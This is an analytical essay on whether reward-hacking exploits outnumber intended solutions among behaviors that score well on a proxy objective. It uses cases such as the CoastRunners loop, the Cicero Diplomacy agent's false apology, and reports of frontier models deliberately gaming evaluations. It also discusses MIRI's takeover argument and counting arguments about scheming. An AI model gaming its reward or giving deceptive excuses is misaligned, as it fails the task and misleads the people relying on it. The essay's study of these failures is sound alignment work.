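# Whether unintended solutions outnumber intended ones among high-scoring behaviors

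## The claim and what counts as an intended solution

Specification gaming, also known as reward hacking, is behavior that satisfies the objective an AI system's designers wrote down without achieving what they wanted. It arises because designers can rarely write down everything they want. Instead, they use something they can measure, such as a game score, a set of tests or a human judge's rating, and a search process looks for behaviors that do well on it. In reinforcement learning, where many of the best-known examples occur, an agent searches by trying actions, receiving a numerical reward and shifting toward whatever earned more. One explanation for why such searches end in unwanted behavior is simply that most high-scoring behaviors are unwanted, so a search for high scores will probably find one of them.

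The boat-racing game CoastRunners is a standard illustration of the problem. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained to play it. Most people take the goal of the game to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the points would reflect the informal goal. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, but still scored about 20 percent more on average than human players.

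The game score is a *proxy objective*, the measure that training optimizes in place of what the designers want. The *high-scoring set* contains every behavior whose proxy score reaches a stated threshold. If the threshold is the average human score, the set for CoastRunners includes both the lagoon loop and the ordinary races of better-than-average players. The loop is an *exploit*, a behavior that scores well but that the designers would reject as not doing the task. A well-steered race to the finish is an *intended solution*, a term defined more carefully below.

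The argument from numbers has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many different behaviors score high on the proxy objective.
2. Most of those behaviors are exploits.
3. Search picks among high-scoring behaviors roughly in proportion to how many there are of each kind.
4. So search usually lands on an exploit.

The *abundance claim* is that, for most proxy objectives, exploits outnumber intended solutions among high-scoring behaviors. This alone does not show that a search will usually end on an exploit, because the search may favor intended solutions. Suppose nine in ten high-scoring behaviors are exploits. A search that is equally likely to settle on any of them ends on an exploit nine times in ten. If it is instead twenty times as likely to settle on any given intended solution as on any given exploit, it ends on an exploit only about three times in ten.

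If an agent explores at random, a natural first approximation is that it finds intended and unintended solutions in proportion to their numbers. This fits some current systems less well, because an agent that reasons its way to the scoring code is not sampling behaviors at random, whatever share of them is unintended. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate* reports that earlier models stumbled on high-reward hacks through random exploration, whereas recent frontier models often reason about how their work will be evaluated and take misaligned actions on purpose.

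### Number, existence, reachability and score

People often use three other claims in place of the abundance claim: that some exploit exists, that exploits are easier for the search to reach, and that exploits score higher than intended solutions. Each can be true even if exploits are rare.

If a thousand behaviors score above the threshold and ten of them are exploits, intended solutions outnumber exploits by 99 to 1. A search that keeps only the highest-scoring behavior will still return an exploit if the ten exploits score highest, and a search that starts right beside an exploit may stop there. If 990 of the thousand are exploits instead, a system that starts by imitating people may still find one of the ten intended solutions. Clark and Amodei suggested learning from human demonstrations as a remedy for CoastRunners, on the grounds that the vast majority of human players would try to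 complete the course and an algorithm that learned from them would do the same.

The claim that unintended solutions exist is the weakest of these claims and the best supported. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a formal version. It takes a finite set of feasible policies (a policy is a rule that fixes what a system does in each situation) and identifies the subset that is acceptable under stated human and safety criteria. The question is then whether optimizing the specified criterion can select a policy outside that subset, and one such policy is enough for the answer to be yes.

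*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by Popov and colleagues in which a robot arm was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The arm was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face when it was not touching the block. Stacking the blocks is relatively difficult, and the arm instead earned the reward by flipping the red block upside down, which raised its bottom face. Flipping was easier than stacking but need not have scored higher, since both put that face at about the same height if the blocks are equally tall. In CoastRunners, by contrast, OpenAI reported that the loop earned more than a boat can earn by completing the course normally.

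| Claim | What has to be true | What the CoastRunners case shows |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | At least one exploit is in the high-scoring set | True: the lagoon loop |
| Score | The best exploits score above the best intended solutions | True, compared with completing the course normally |
| Reachability | The search arrives at exploits more easily than at intended solutions | The agent reached one exploit; OpenAI gave no comparison |
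| Number | Exploits outnumber intended solutions in the high-scoring set | Nothing, at the threshold of an average human score |

Unintended solutions' higher scores do make them more numerous when the threshold is above anything a normal race can earn, because only loops and similar behaviors then remain in the high-scoring set. This result covers only one extreme threshold, and OpenAI did not report how many behaviors of either kind score above a more modest one.

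*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) shows how easily claims about the score, number and reachability of exploits can be mixed together. Its author first describes the hacking policy as the deeper optimum of the reward function and the wanted behavior as merely metastable, meaning that it lasts until a strong enough push dislodges it. This is a claim about score. The author later says there are "too many crazy reward hacks" in a massive action space for anyone to patch them all, which is a claim about number. The author also concedes that even "win this game of Go" has an exploit in principle, since an agent could hack the computer running the game, but that this exploit can be so distant from normal play that it is effectively unreachable. All of these claims may be right, but their practical consequences differ. If a few top-scoring exploits cause most of the trouble,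 patching them one at a time could work well, but if exploits are numerous and easy to reach, each patch mostly sends the search to the next one.

### Where the abundance claim appears

Authors who write about proxy objectives mostly imply the abundance claim. They point out that exploits are very numerous but don't compare their number with that of intended solutions. Krakovna and colleagues refer to the "sheer number of ways" in which an agent can game a specification. The textbook section *Social Impact* uses the example of a delivery robot that should not spill coffee on the carpet or run over cats to argue that the robot could go wrong in too many ways for anyone to specify them all for each task.

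Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, come closer with a mathematical model. They study objectives that judge an agent only by the outcomes it brings about, and they derive a lower bound on how much information about the designer's true preferences a safe objective must contain. They note that a designer can usually patch an objective against a particular failure once someone has identified it, but that the space of possible failures is too large to list and exclude in advance. In the setting they consider, the vast majority of outcomes are worth close to nothing to the designer, and much less than the present state. This compares good and bad outcomes among all outcomes, whereas the abundance claim concerns only behaviors that score high on the proxy. In their model, even random behavior is safe, because an agent needs competence to bring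 about an extreme outcome.

A count of exploits alone is weak evidence about their share of high-scoring behaviors. The delivery robot can go wrong in countless ways, but it can also reach the right desk by countless harmless routes. Because failures are so hard to list, designers cannot write out every exclusion beforehand. This makes it hard to repair a proxy objective by adding exceptions, even if exploits are a small share of what scores well.

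The clearest explicit version of the claim is about plans for ambitious technology rather than game scores. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), MIRI considers a plan drawn at random from the space of all writable plans, weighted by length, and known only to achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as fast-running whole-brain emulation (a working simulation of a human brain on a computer). MIRI claims that carrying out this plan would kill all humans with very high probability. Success at anything so hard usually requires knowledge and capabilities that are enough to do many other dangerous things. Plans are also more likely to succeed if they include steps that gather resources and remove threats, and humans are made of usable resources and could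 become threats. MIRI accepts that some successful plans are harmless but holds that the vast majority are not.

Unlike the remarks about reward hacking, this argument specifies a population of plans, a rule for weighting them, a condition of success and a claim about the majority. MIRI adds the premise that current machine learning is on track to produce things more like randomly sampled plans than like the plans of a civilization of brilliant humans. The argument does not easily extend to ordinary proxy objectives, because it depends on how hard the goal is, and nothing in it implies that most ways of stacking a block, or of getting points for trying, involve seizing resources. MIRI gives a reason to expect most plans to be dangerous but does not count them. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* disputed the premise about machine learning, arguing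 that training samples from the simple neural networks that fit the training signal well, not evenly from all of them. Other writers have made related counting arguments about the goals that AI systems acquire, rather than the plans they carry out.

### Two readings of "intended"

Whether exploits outnumber intended solutions depends on which behaviors count as intended, and common definitions leave that open. *Social Impact* defines reward hacking as optimizing a reward in a way that whoever specified it did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising AI behavior, defines it as an agent finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. Taken literally, both definitions cover every surprising but effective solution, including welcome ones.

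On a narrow reading, the intended solution is the behavior that the designer pictured. It is then almost trivially true that unintended solutions outnumber intended ones, because a designer pictures one way of doing a task, or perhaps a handful, and any reasonably rich environment allows many more that score just as well. For the CoastRunners agent, every racing line that Clark and Amodei didn't imagine would count as unintended, even one that won the race. Unintended solutions in this sense are no reason to worry, even if they are the majority.

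On a broad reading, an intended solution is any behavior that the designers would accept, on reflection, as doing the task, whether or not they foresaw it. The acceptable subset in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* fits this definition. The broad reading is the one worth testing, because it allows for extremely many intended solutions, so the claim that unintended ones outnumber them could be false.

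Move 37 shows how much the two readings can differ. AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, made the move in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. It was a shoulder hit, which Go players learn to make on the third or fourth line of the board, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team, recalled that players were so shocked that they suspected the operator had made a mistake. According to Marc Lanctot's account in Dharna and colleagues' collection, the colleague explaining the match in DeepMind's London office paused, taken aback, and people there spent the next hour or two unsure how the game would go. AlphaGo won, and the move has since become part of what Go players know. The move was unintended on the narrow reading, because no one had pictured it, but intended on the broad reading, because the designers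 wanted a program that wins at Go and this was a way of winning. The words "on reflection" matter here, because someone judging the move in the first minute might well have concluded that something had gone wrong.

Go also shows that the abundance claim, on the broad reading, can fail for a particular proxy objective. MIRI points out that AlphaGo's hypothesis space contains only sequences of Go board states. Within that space, it is hard to think of a way of winning that DeepMind would not have counted as a win. The high-scoring set presumably contained a huge variety of strategies, nearly all of them acceptable, though people had pictured almost none of them. The exploit that remains in principle, hacking the underlying computer, was not among the behaviors available to AlphaGo. One case does not refute a claim about most proxy objectives, but it shows that the variety of high-scoring behavior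 is not by itself evidence of exploits.

The flipped Lego block is unintended on both readings. The experimenters had not pictured it, and they would not accept it on reflection, because they wanted one block on top of the other. But Krakovna and colleagues write that if researchers are only testing whether a learning algorithm can find ways to earn a stated reward, gaming the specification is a "good sign". A researcher with that aim could accept the flip, which would then be classed as intended even though the robot's behavior and the reward were the same. Whether a solution is acceptable therefore depends on the people judging it and the task, and anyone counting solutions has to fix both before starting.

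Cicero is harder to classify. Meta AI built it in 2022 to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances in conversation and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Its messages were supposed to match its plans, so it generally did not lie about what it was going to do. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player involved in its development, told Dharna and colleagues that when Cicero had decided to act against another player, it would generate honest candidate messages. A filter that checked whether sending them was strategically advantageous would then reject them all, so the player heard nothing. In the next round, Cicero would often open by apologizing for not having seen the player's message in time, presumably because people in its training data say such things after a silence. The player often excused the move and kept cooperating.

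On the narrow reading, this behavior is unintended. On the broad reading, the answer depends on what the task was. Diplomacy rewards well-timed betrayal, so a team that wanted a strong player could accept the silences and the excuse as good play. A team that wanted an honest negotiator would object to the excuse because it was false, even though it misrepresented the past rather than Cicero's plans. Dharna and colleagues discuss the case in their chapter on superhuman performance rather than the one on reward hacking, though they describe Cicero as having learned to exploit features of the communication phase.

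Krakovna and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, put Move 37 and the flipped block at opposite ends of a spectrum of unexpected solutions, but remark that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them." Where a solution falls on the spectrum depends on how correct the specification is. An agent's creativity produces desirable novelty when the specification is right and gaming when it is wrong. This is a reasonable account of the cause but not an independent test, since people usually discover that a specification was wrong by looking at a solution and rejecting it.

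Without a sharp line between intended and unintended solutions, judges can still count high-scoring behaviors by sorting them into clear exploits, clear intended solutions and disputed cases. If clear exploits outnumber the other two groups combined, the abundance claim holds for that proxy objective however the disputes are resolved. If there are enough disputed cases to change the result, the claim is neither definitely true nor definitely false for that objective.

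People also disagree about whether merely poor work counts as an exploit. The 2018 post *Specification gaming examples in AI*, which introduced a widely used catalogue of cases, reserves the term for behaviors that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions", though it calls the category somewhat vague. In the dungeon game NetHack, the ultimate goal is to retrieve an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. Agents do this so rarely that they can't learn from a reward for it alone, so researchers commonly train them on the game score instead. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over. Dharna and colleagues class this as reward hacking, but killing monsters is a normal part of the game, so it looks more like an incomplete attempt than a trick. If "exploit" covers every high-scoring behavior that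 the designers would reject as not doing the task, incomplete attempts count and the abundance claim is easier to satisfy. The claim is considerably stronger if only clear hacks count.

Intended solutions can also score low. A CoastRunners boat that finishes first but misses most of the targets has done what OpenAI wanted, yet it earns few points. Software tests sometimes reject correct programs too. High-scoring behaviors and acceptable behaviors therefore overlap only partly. The abundance claim compares the overlap with the rest of the high-scoring set, and leaves out acceptable behaviors that score below the threshold. So exploits can be in the majority because the proxy objective gives high scores to many behaviors the designers would reject, or because it gives low scores to many they would accept.

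## How the answer depends on what is counted

Even when everyone agrees on the score threshold and on what the designers would accept, it can still be unclear whether exploits are in the majority. The answer also depends on what counts as one behavior and how much weight each behavior gets. Mathematicians call a rule that assigns sizes to sets a *measure*, and here the sets contain behaviors and the sizes can be plain counts or probabilities. Without a unit and a measure, "most" has no meaning, and different choices can give very different answers for the same system and score.

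### A boat on a ring

Suppose a boat moves around a ring of four cells. Each move takes it one cell forward or back and earns one point in either direction. A run lasts eight moves, so every possible run scores eight points and belongs to the high-scoring set. The designers want forward laps, so they accept only the run of eight forward moves, which makes two full laps.

The most obvious unit to count is the sequence of moves. There are 2^8, or 256, sequences, and one of them is intended, so exploits outnumber intended solutions by 255 to 1.

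However, many learning systems learn a policy instead of choosing a list of moves in advance. The simplest policies for this boat assign one fixed action to each cell. With four cells and two possible actions in each, there are 2^4, or 16, such policies. Again only one of them, forward everywhere, is intended, so the ratio of unintended to intended policies is now 15 to 1.

Some of those rules produce the same run. Suppose the cells are A, B, C and D in forward order, and the boat starts in A. If the rule is forward in A and back in B, the boat shuttles between A and B for the whole run. It never reaches C or D, so the four rules that differ only in those cells produce the same run. In total, the 16 rules produce eight distinct runs: forward laps, backward laps, and six in which the boat ends up shuttling between two neighboring cells. Counted by run, the ratio of unintended to intended solutions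 is therefore 7 to 1.

The count of sequences also depends on how long the run is. If it lasts 20 moves, only 1 of 1,048,576 sequences is intended, but there are still 16 rules and eight distinct runs. Lengthening the run can therefore make the intended solution arbitrarily rare among sequences, even though the boat and the reward stay the same. The count also depends on how strict the designers are. If they accepted any eight-move run in which the boat gets a full lap ahead of its starting point, 46 of the 256 sequences would be intended.

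Each of these ratios gives every unit the same weight, but a real boat may not, so none of them is a prediction. Suppose the boat picks its first move at random and then repeats its previous move with probability 0.9. It proposes the intended run of eight forward moves with probability 0.5 × 0.9^7, or about 24 percent, which is 61 times the run's probability if all sequences were equally likely. Exploits still make up the other 76 percent, and nearly a third of that is laps in the wrong direction. If the boat instead always starts forward and repeats its previous move with probability 0.95, it proposes the intended run about 70 percent of the time, so exploits are now the minority even though the high-scoring set is the same.

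| What gets counted | Size of the top-scoring set | Intended share |
|---|---|---|
| Action sequences, all equal | 256 | 0.4% |
| Fixed rules, all equal | 16 | 6.3% |
| Distinct runs from cell A, all equal | 8 | 12.5% |
| Action sequences, weighted by a random first move and a 0.9 chance of repeating | 256 | 24% |
| Action sequences, if only forward moves earn points | 1 | 100% |

Unlike the others, the last row changes the reward. If only forward moves earn points, eight forward moves is the only run that scores eight. The intended solution is then the only top-scoring run, so exploits cannot be the majority under any unit or weighting.

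### Splitting and merging near-duplicates

The ring example makes intended solutions look rare, but it is just as easy to construct one where they are common. A robot starts in one corner of a 5 by 5 grid and has eight moves to reach the opposite corner. It must make four moves right and four moves down, in any order, which allows 70 routes, all acceptable to the designers. If the simulator also has a bug that sends the robot to the far corner when it pushes up against the outer wall on its first move, there are 70 intended solutions and one glitch.

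That count assumes that the run ends when the robot arrives. Suppose instead that the simulator keeps accepting commands until all eight are used up, and the score records only whether the robot ever reached the corner. After the glitch, each of the remaining seven commands can be any of the four directions, so 4^7, or 16,384, command sequences use the glitch, while still only 70 reach the corner without it. Changing when a run ends therefore reduces intended solutions from nearly 99 percent of the high-scoring set to 0.4 percent. Merging the duplicates on both sides would leave one intended solution, walking, and one unintended solution, glitching.

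How to treat duplicates depends on what the count is for. A designer who wants to know how many bugs to fix should count the glitch once, since one repair removes all 16,384 sequences. Predicting what a search will find requires knowing how often the search tries each kind of solution, and neither 1 nor 16,384 gives that without further assumptions about the search.

### Infinite sets and the principle of indifference

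Real policies rarely come in sets small enough to list. A boat with a steering wheel can turn by any angle, and a neural network's behavior depends on many adjustable numerical weights. If both exploits and intended solutions form continuous ranges, there are infinitely many of each, and counting can't compare them. Shackel (2007), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, notes that the points of any two line segments can be paired one to one, even if one segment is much longer. Saying that one segment is bigger requires a measure, in this case length.

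A network has only finitely many settings, because computers store numbers with limited precision. Counting every storable setting equally is still a choice of measure. It gives more weight to values near zero, because floating-point formats, the usual way of storing these numbers, pack far more distinct values there than farther away.

For continuous quantities, an even spread over one variable is an uneven spread over another. *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (Huemer, 2009) gives the example of Sue, who drove 100 miles in between one and two hours. If all durations in that range are equally likely, the chance that she took less than an hour and a half is one half. But her average speed was between 50 and 100 miles per hour, and if all speeds in that range are equally likely, the chance is two thirds.

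In a slight variation on the example, a proxy objective gives full marks to any trip of one to two hours, while the designers accept only trips of up to 84 minutes. Intended trips make up 40 percent of the high-scoring trips when measured by duration, but 57 percent when measured by average speed. Unintended solutions therefore outnumber intended ones on the first measure but not on the second, even though the trips are the same.

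People who feel no need to choose a measure often rely on the *principle of indifference*, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no known reason to favor any of them. Critics object that some arguments that AI systems will scheme (secretly pursue their own aims while appearing cooperative) depend on this principle. The principle is intuitive. Huemer thinks it is nearly true by definition if probability measures how much reason someone has to believe something. Having more reason to believe A than B would be a reason to prefer A, so if you have no reason to prefer either, the two seem equally probable. The principle also works well for a shuffled pack of cards. The question is whether it can supply a measure for sets like the set of all policies.

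### Bertrand's chord paradox

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand argued in the 1880s that it can't do so for infinite sets. Draw a circle with an equilateral triangle inside it, its corners touching the circle. Now pick a random chord, meaning a straight line that joins two points on the circle. How likely is it to be longer than the triangle's sides? There are at least three plausible ways to work it out:

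- Fix one end of the chord at a corner of the triangle and choose the other end evenly around the circle. The chord is longer than a side if its other end lands on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle. The probability is 1/3.
- Choose a radius, choose a point evenly along it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer if the point lies on the inner half of the radius. The probability is 1/2.
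- Choose a point evenly over the area inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The chord is longer if the point lies within half a radius of the center, a region with a quarter of the total area. The probability is 1/4.

Each method spreads probability evenly over a different quantity, and nothing in the question favors one method over the others. Shackel (2024), in *Brentano's Solution to Bertrand's Paradox*, calls this a true paradox because the principle of indifference seems necessarily true yet implies that 1/3, 1/2 and 1/4 are the same number.

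The problem, as Shackel explains in his earlier paper, is that the principle yields probabilities on a continuous set only after someone supplies a measure μ. The probability of a subset A of the whole set X is then μ(A)/μ(X). Chords have no natural measure, so each of Bertrand's methods uses the measure of another set by matching chords to angles, points on a line or points in a disk. Shackel finds a reason to reject the midpoint method. All diameters have the same midpoint, so the method gives the entire infinite family of diameters a probability of zero. Two conflicting answers remain, and he thinks it likely that for any number between 0 and 1, some matching would produce that answer. Gyenis and Rédei (2015), in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, interpret the paradox less dramatically, as a proof that relabeling a set of possibilities does not always preserve their probabilities.

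The same policy can be described as a setting of network weights, a table of actions or the path a boat takes through the water. "Most high-scoring policies" can mean something different depending on which of these is counted.

### Attempts to rescue the principle

Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, argued that Bertrand's question has one right answer after all. The question doesn't mention the size or position of the circle. If it has a definite answer, then, that answer must stay the same when the circle shrinks or shifts a little. Jaynes described each chord by the distance r of its midpoint from the center of a circle of radius R, and looked for a probability density f(r) over the disk that met this requirement. Changes of size restrict it to the family

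f(r) = q r^(q−2) / (2πR^q),

where q is a positive constant. The probability of a longer chord is then (1/2)^q. No value of q gives Bertrand's first distribution, while q = 1 gives his second and q = 2 his third. Shifts of position rule out everything except q = 1, so the answer is 1/2.

Jaynes also tested this prediction. He and a colleague stood and tossed broom straws onto a five-inch circle on the floor, and the lengths of the chords from 128 successful tosses closely matched it. But he wrote that having no reason to prefer one event to another "is not enough to make them occur equally often". A precise enough machine could toss straws to produce any distribution of chords on a given circle. His prediction holds when the tosser's aim is so poor that the straws scatter over an area much larger than the circle, because such a tosser lacks the skill to produce different patterns on nearby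 circles.

Shackel objects that Jaynes solved the problem of tossed straws, not the one Bertrand posed. Requiring the answer to stay the same when the circle is shifted makes sense if chords come from long lines lying across many possible circles, as straws do. Other ways of choosing chords are no less random. Picking both ends with two independent spins of a pointer gives longer chords a third of the time, while marking midpoints with darts that land evenly over the circle gives them a quarter of the time. Shackel and Rowbottom (2020), in *Bertrand's paradox and the maximum entropy principle*, argue that choosing the most spread-out distribution that fits the known facts, a popular replacement for indifference, doesn't solve the chord problem any better.

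Comparing training to a coin toss gives little support for deriving a measure over behaviors from symmetry alone. Unlike an unskilled tosser, a learning system may start with habits, a particular architecture or a history of imitating people, any of which can favor some behaviors over others.

Huemer accepts that indifference gives conflicting results when applied to just any variable. He proposes spreading probability evenly over the variables that are more basic in the order of explanation, where causes come before their effects and the parts of an object come before the whole. Sue's speed causes her trip to take as long as it does, which favors spreading probability evenly over speeds and gives an answer of two thirds.

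He is interested in whether people can learn from experience, and the answer depends heavily on the unit of counting. For a process with two possible outcomes, there seem to be two reasonable ways to be indifferent: treating every sequence of outcomes as equally likely, or treating every *proportion* of outcomes as equally likely. A long run of one outcome is no evidence about what comes next under the first method, but strong evidence under the second. For the eight-move boat, equal sequences give all-forward a probability of 1/256, and after seven forward moves the eighth is forward with probability 1/2. Equal proportions give all-forward a probability of 1/9, because the number of forward moves can be anything from zero to eight, and after seven forward moves the eighth is forward with probability 8/9.

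Explanatory priority helps with the boat. A rule causes a sequence of moves, so rules are the better unit to count, and 1 in 16 is a better starting point than 1 in 256. But the rule has causes too. If a neural network implements it, the rule depends on the network's weights, which depend on where training began and what happened during it, and it isn't obvious where to stop. Finding the right level also doesn't settle how to describe it, since an even spread over speeds is an uneven spread over their squares. If we follow the explanation all the way back, we seem to end up describing the process that produces the behavior instead of applying a rule for handling ignorance.

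Some philosophers would start by specifying how the chord is chosen. Marinoff, whose response Shackel discusses, argues that Bertrand treated several questions as one, and that each has its own answer once the procedure for choosing the chord is specified. Shackel replies, following van Fraassen, that the principle of indifference was meant for cases where no procedure has been specified, so specifying one abandons the principle instead of saving it. Shackel's 2024 book on the paradox proposes a more general principle that limits where indifference applies. Giving up indifference matters little for the abundance claim, because the claim is meant to predict what a search will find, and a search is a procedure that people can specify.

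### Weighting behaviors by how often a search proposes them

Norton notes in *Problems for Probability* that the physical setup of a mechanical randomizer makes its probabilities unambiguous. For example, people make dice as perfect cubes and roll them vigorously. The equivalent for a search process is its *base distribution*, the probabilities with which it proposes behaviors before taking their scores into account. The relevant share of exploits is then the probability of proposing a high-scoring exploit divided by the probability of proposing any high-scoring behavior. If a search keeps proposing behaviors from this distribution until one passes the high-score threshold, this share is exactly its chance of ending on an exploit.

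Using a base distribution also keeps duplicates from affecting the comparison. Suppose the robot on the grid chooses each command at random from the four directions. A quarter of the time, its first move is up, which triggers the glitch. It follows one of the 70 intended routes only about 0.1 percent of the time, because it needs eight suitable moves in a row. The glitch is therefore 234 times as likely whether or not the run ends on arrival, even though counting solutions gave opposite majorities for these two versions of the simulator.

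The choice of how to weight behaviors determines which premise of the argument is hard to support. If every behavior counts equally, it may be fairly easy to show that most high-scoring behaviors are exploits, but there is little reason to expect a search to pick exploits in proportion to their number. If behaviors are weighted by the base distribution, a search that keeps its first success does pick in proportion to those weights, and the difficulty is in showing that exploits have most of the weight. Researchers can estimate that share without listing every behavior by letting a system propose many behaviors before any training on the score, keeping those that score well, and asking people to sort them into exploits and intended solutions.

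Most training, however, continues after the first success. It changes the system as it goes, so later proposals come from a different distribution. Predicting the end result therefore also requires measuring which behaviors training makes more likely along the way.

Even natural measures can disagree about whether exploits are in the majority. In the grid, two quite natural ways of recording the same commands give opposite majorities. A defender of the abundance claim could still reply that care in choosing a measure is unnecessary because almost any natural measure gives the same verdict. The ring gives this reply some support, since exploits are in the majority there whether the unit is a sequence, a rule or a distinct run. People also reject some measures as silly. Huemer considers someone with an unknown playing card in his pocket. Dividing the possibilities into "three", "four" and "something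 else", and then into clubs and not clubs, gives the four of clubs a chance of 1/6, which nobody finds as natural as 1/52.

The reply is more convincing when exploits lead by an enormous margin. MIRI weighted its space of plans by length, but a plan's length depends on the language it is written in. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, examines this issue for a theory of prediction that gives more probability to data that short programs can generate. Any two universal machines, each able to run every possible program, can imitate each other with a fixed amount of extra code, so they agree on program lengths up to a constant. But for any particular sequence, the ratio between the probabilities it gets under two choices of machine can be "literally anything". If each extra bit of length halves a plan's weight, a ten-bit difference between languages can cancel a thousandfold lead.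 A lead of 2 to the power of a million would remain under any change of language except one contrived to favor intended solutions.

The phrase "almost any measure" is also somewhat circular, because a claim about most measures requires a measure over measures. Shackel considers a similar approach to Bertrand's paradox about random chords, averaging over all possible measures with equal weight, and argues that the paradox recurs one level up.

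A better version of the reply, which doesn't count measures, holds that intended solutions get most of the weight only if someone has built information about the designers' wishes into the measure. This is plausible for the ring, where the score is the same in both directions and so doesn't indicate which one the designers want. But it restricts the argument to searches that start without such information. Almost every string of a hundred letters is gibberish on any weighting that ignores English, but a person who knows English mostly types sentences. Clark and Amodei's proposal to train the CoastRunners agent on human demonstrations would have used this kind of information.

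## How unchecked requirements add unintended solutions

The best formal argument for the abundance claim is based on the requirements that a proxy objective doesn't check. Suppose a task has m yes-or-no requirements, and a behavior does the task only if it meets all of them. The delivery robot, for example, has to reach the right desk, keep the coffee in the cup and avoid the cat. The proxy checks k of the requirements and gives a high score to any behavior that meets those k.

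Each behavior then has a pattern of m yeses and noes, one for each requirement. A passing behavior has a yes for all k checked requirements and either answer for the other m−k, so 2^(m−k) patterns pass. Only one of them has a yes for every requirement. If every pattern counts equally, intended solutions make up 1/2^(m−k) of the high-scoring set. With 20 requirements and a proxy that checks 15, that is 1 in 32, or about 3 percent.

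The share of intended solutions here depends on the number of unchecked requirements, not the fraction the proxy covers. A proxy that checks 995 of 1,000 requirements also leaves intended solutions at 1 in 32. Each extra check doubles their share, which is why a stronger test suite can reject many of the wrong programs that a weaker one passes.

The formula assumes that designers reject every behavior that falls short in any respect. Of the 31 unintended patterns in the example, five miss one requirement and ten miss two. If the designers would accept one or two misses, half of the 32 patterns count as intended. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) criticizes theoretical results about misspecified objectives for typically not separating suboptimal outcomes from catastrophic ones. The formula has the same weakness, since it counts knocking over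 a vase and burning down the house alike as missed requirements.

### Features that nobody cares about

Behaviors also differ in many ways that affect neither their score nor whether the designers would accept them, such as which of two equally good corridors the robot takes. If there are n such yes-or-no features, each of the 32 passing patterns comes in 2^n versions. The numbers of intended and unintended solutions both grow by a factor of 2^n, so the ratio stays at 31 unintended solutions to 1 intended.

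The size of a space of behaviors doesn't by itself show that unintended solutions outnumber intended ones among high-scoring behaviors. For size to support that claim, the behaviors must differ in features that the designers care about and the proxy ignores. Most of the variety in Go is in other features.

The cancellation requires the irrelevant features to be equally free on both sides. They weren't in the grid example, because the simulator kept accepting commands after the glitch.

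### How often passing behaviors meet the unchecked requirements

Counting all patterns equally means assuming that a passing behavior meets each unchecked requirement half the time, independently of the others. Real requirements may hold much more often. If each of the m−k unchecked requirements holds with probability p among passing behaviors, still independently, the intended share is p^(m−k). These probabilities can come from the search's base distribution, so this version doesn't require every pattern to be equally likely.

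| Chance p that a passing behavior meets each unchecked requirement | Intended share, 5 unchecked | Intended share, 50 unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | About 1 in 10^15 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 61% |

With five unchecked requirements, unintended solutions are the majority only if p is below about 0.87. At p = 0.99, it takes 69 unchecked requirements to bring the intended share below half. The claim that unintended solutions outnumber intended ones therefore requires an assumption about p as well as the observation that proxies are incomplete.

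I doubt that any single value of p fits most tasks.

Some requirements hold by default. Very few ways of moving a Lego block set fire to the table, so a proxy that doesn't check for fire lets in almost no unintended solutions as a result. Other requirements hold only if something in the search favors them, such as the requirement that a program correctly handle a rare input that no test includes. If the requirements have different probabilities, the intended share is the product of those probabilities, so a single low one is enough to make the share small. If only a tenth of passing behaviors meet some requirement, at most a tenth of them can be intended solutions, however reliably the other requirements hold.

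The share of passing behaviors that are intended depends as much on whether the requirements are independent as on p. Suppose each of five unchecked requirements holds in 80 percent of passing behaviors. If the requirements are independent, 33 percent of passing behaviors are intended. If the same behaviors meet all five, as might happen when a system imitates careful people, the share is 80 percent. If every passing behavior breaks exactly one of the five, none are intended.

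### Omitted attributes that compete with the proxy

Competition for resources is one reason to expect the unfavorable kind of dependence. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L attributes of the world and gives a robot a proxy that includes only J of them. More of any attribute is better for the person, but a constraint limits how much of all the attributes the world can hold at once.

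They prove that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the state wouldn't be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a content recommender with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers put only the first two in the proxy. For a worked example, suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a utility of 16, and no attribute can fall below zero. As the recommender shifts resources toward the two proxy attributes, utility rises to 20, when all four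 attributes equal 5, then falls to about 14, when the first two are at 7.1 and the others at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in their own simulation, and true utility ended below its starting point whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

Another theorem gives the conditions under which any incomplete proxy makes the person arbitrarily worse off. Roughly, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and even unlimited gains in one attribute must not make up for unlimited losses in another. Letting the person revise the proxy periodically can prevent this loss.

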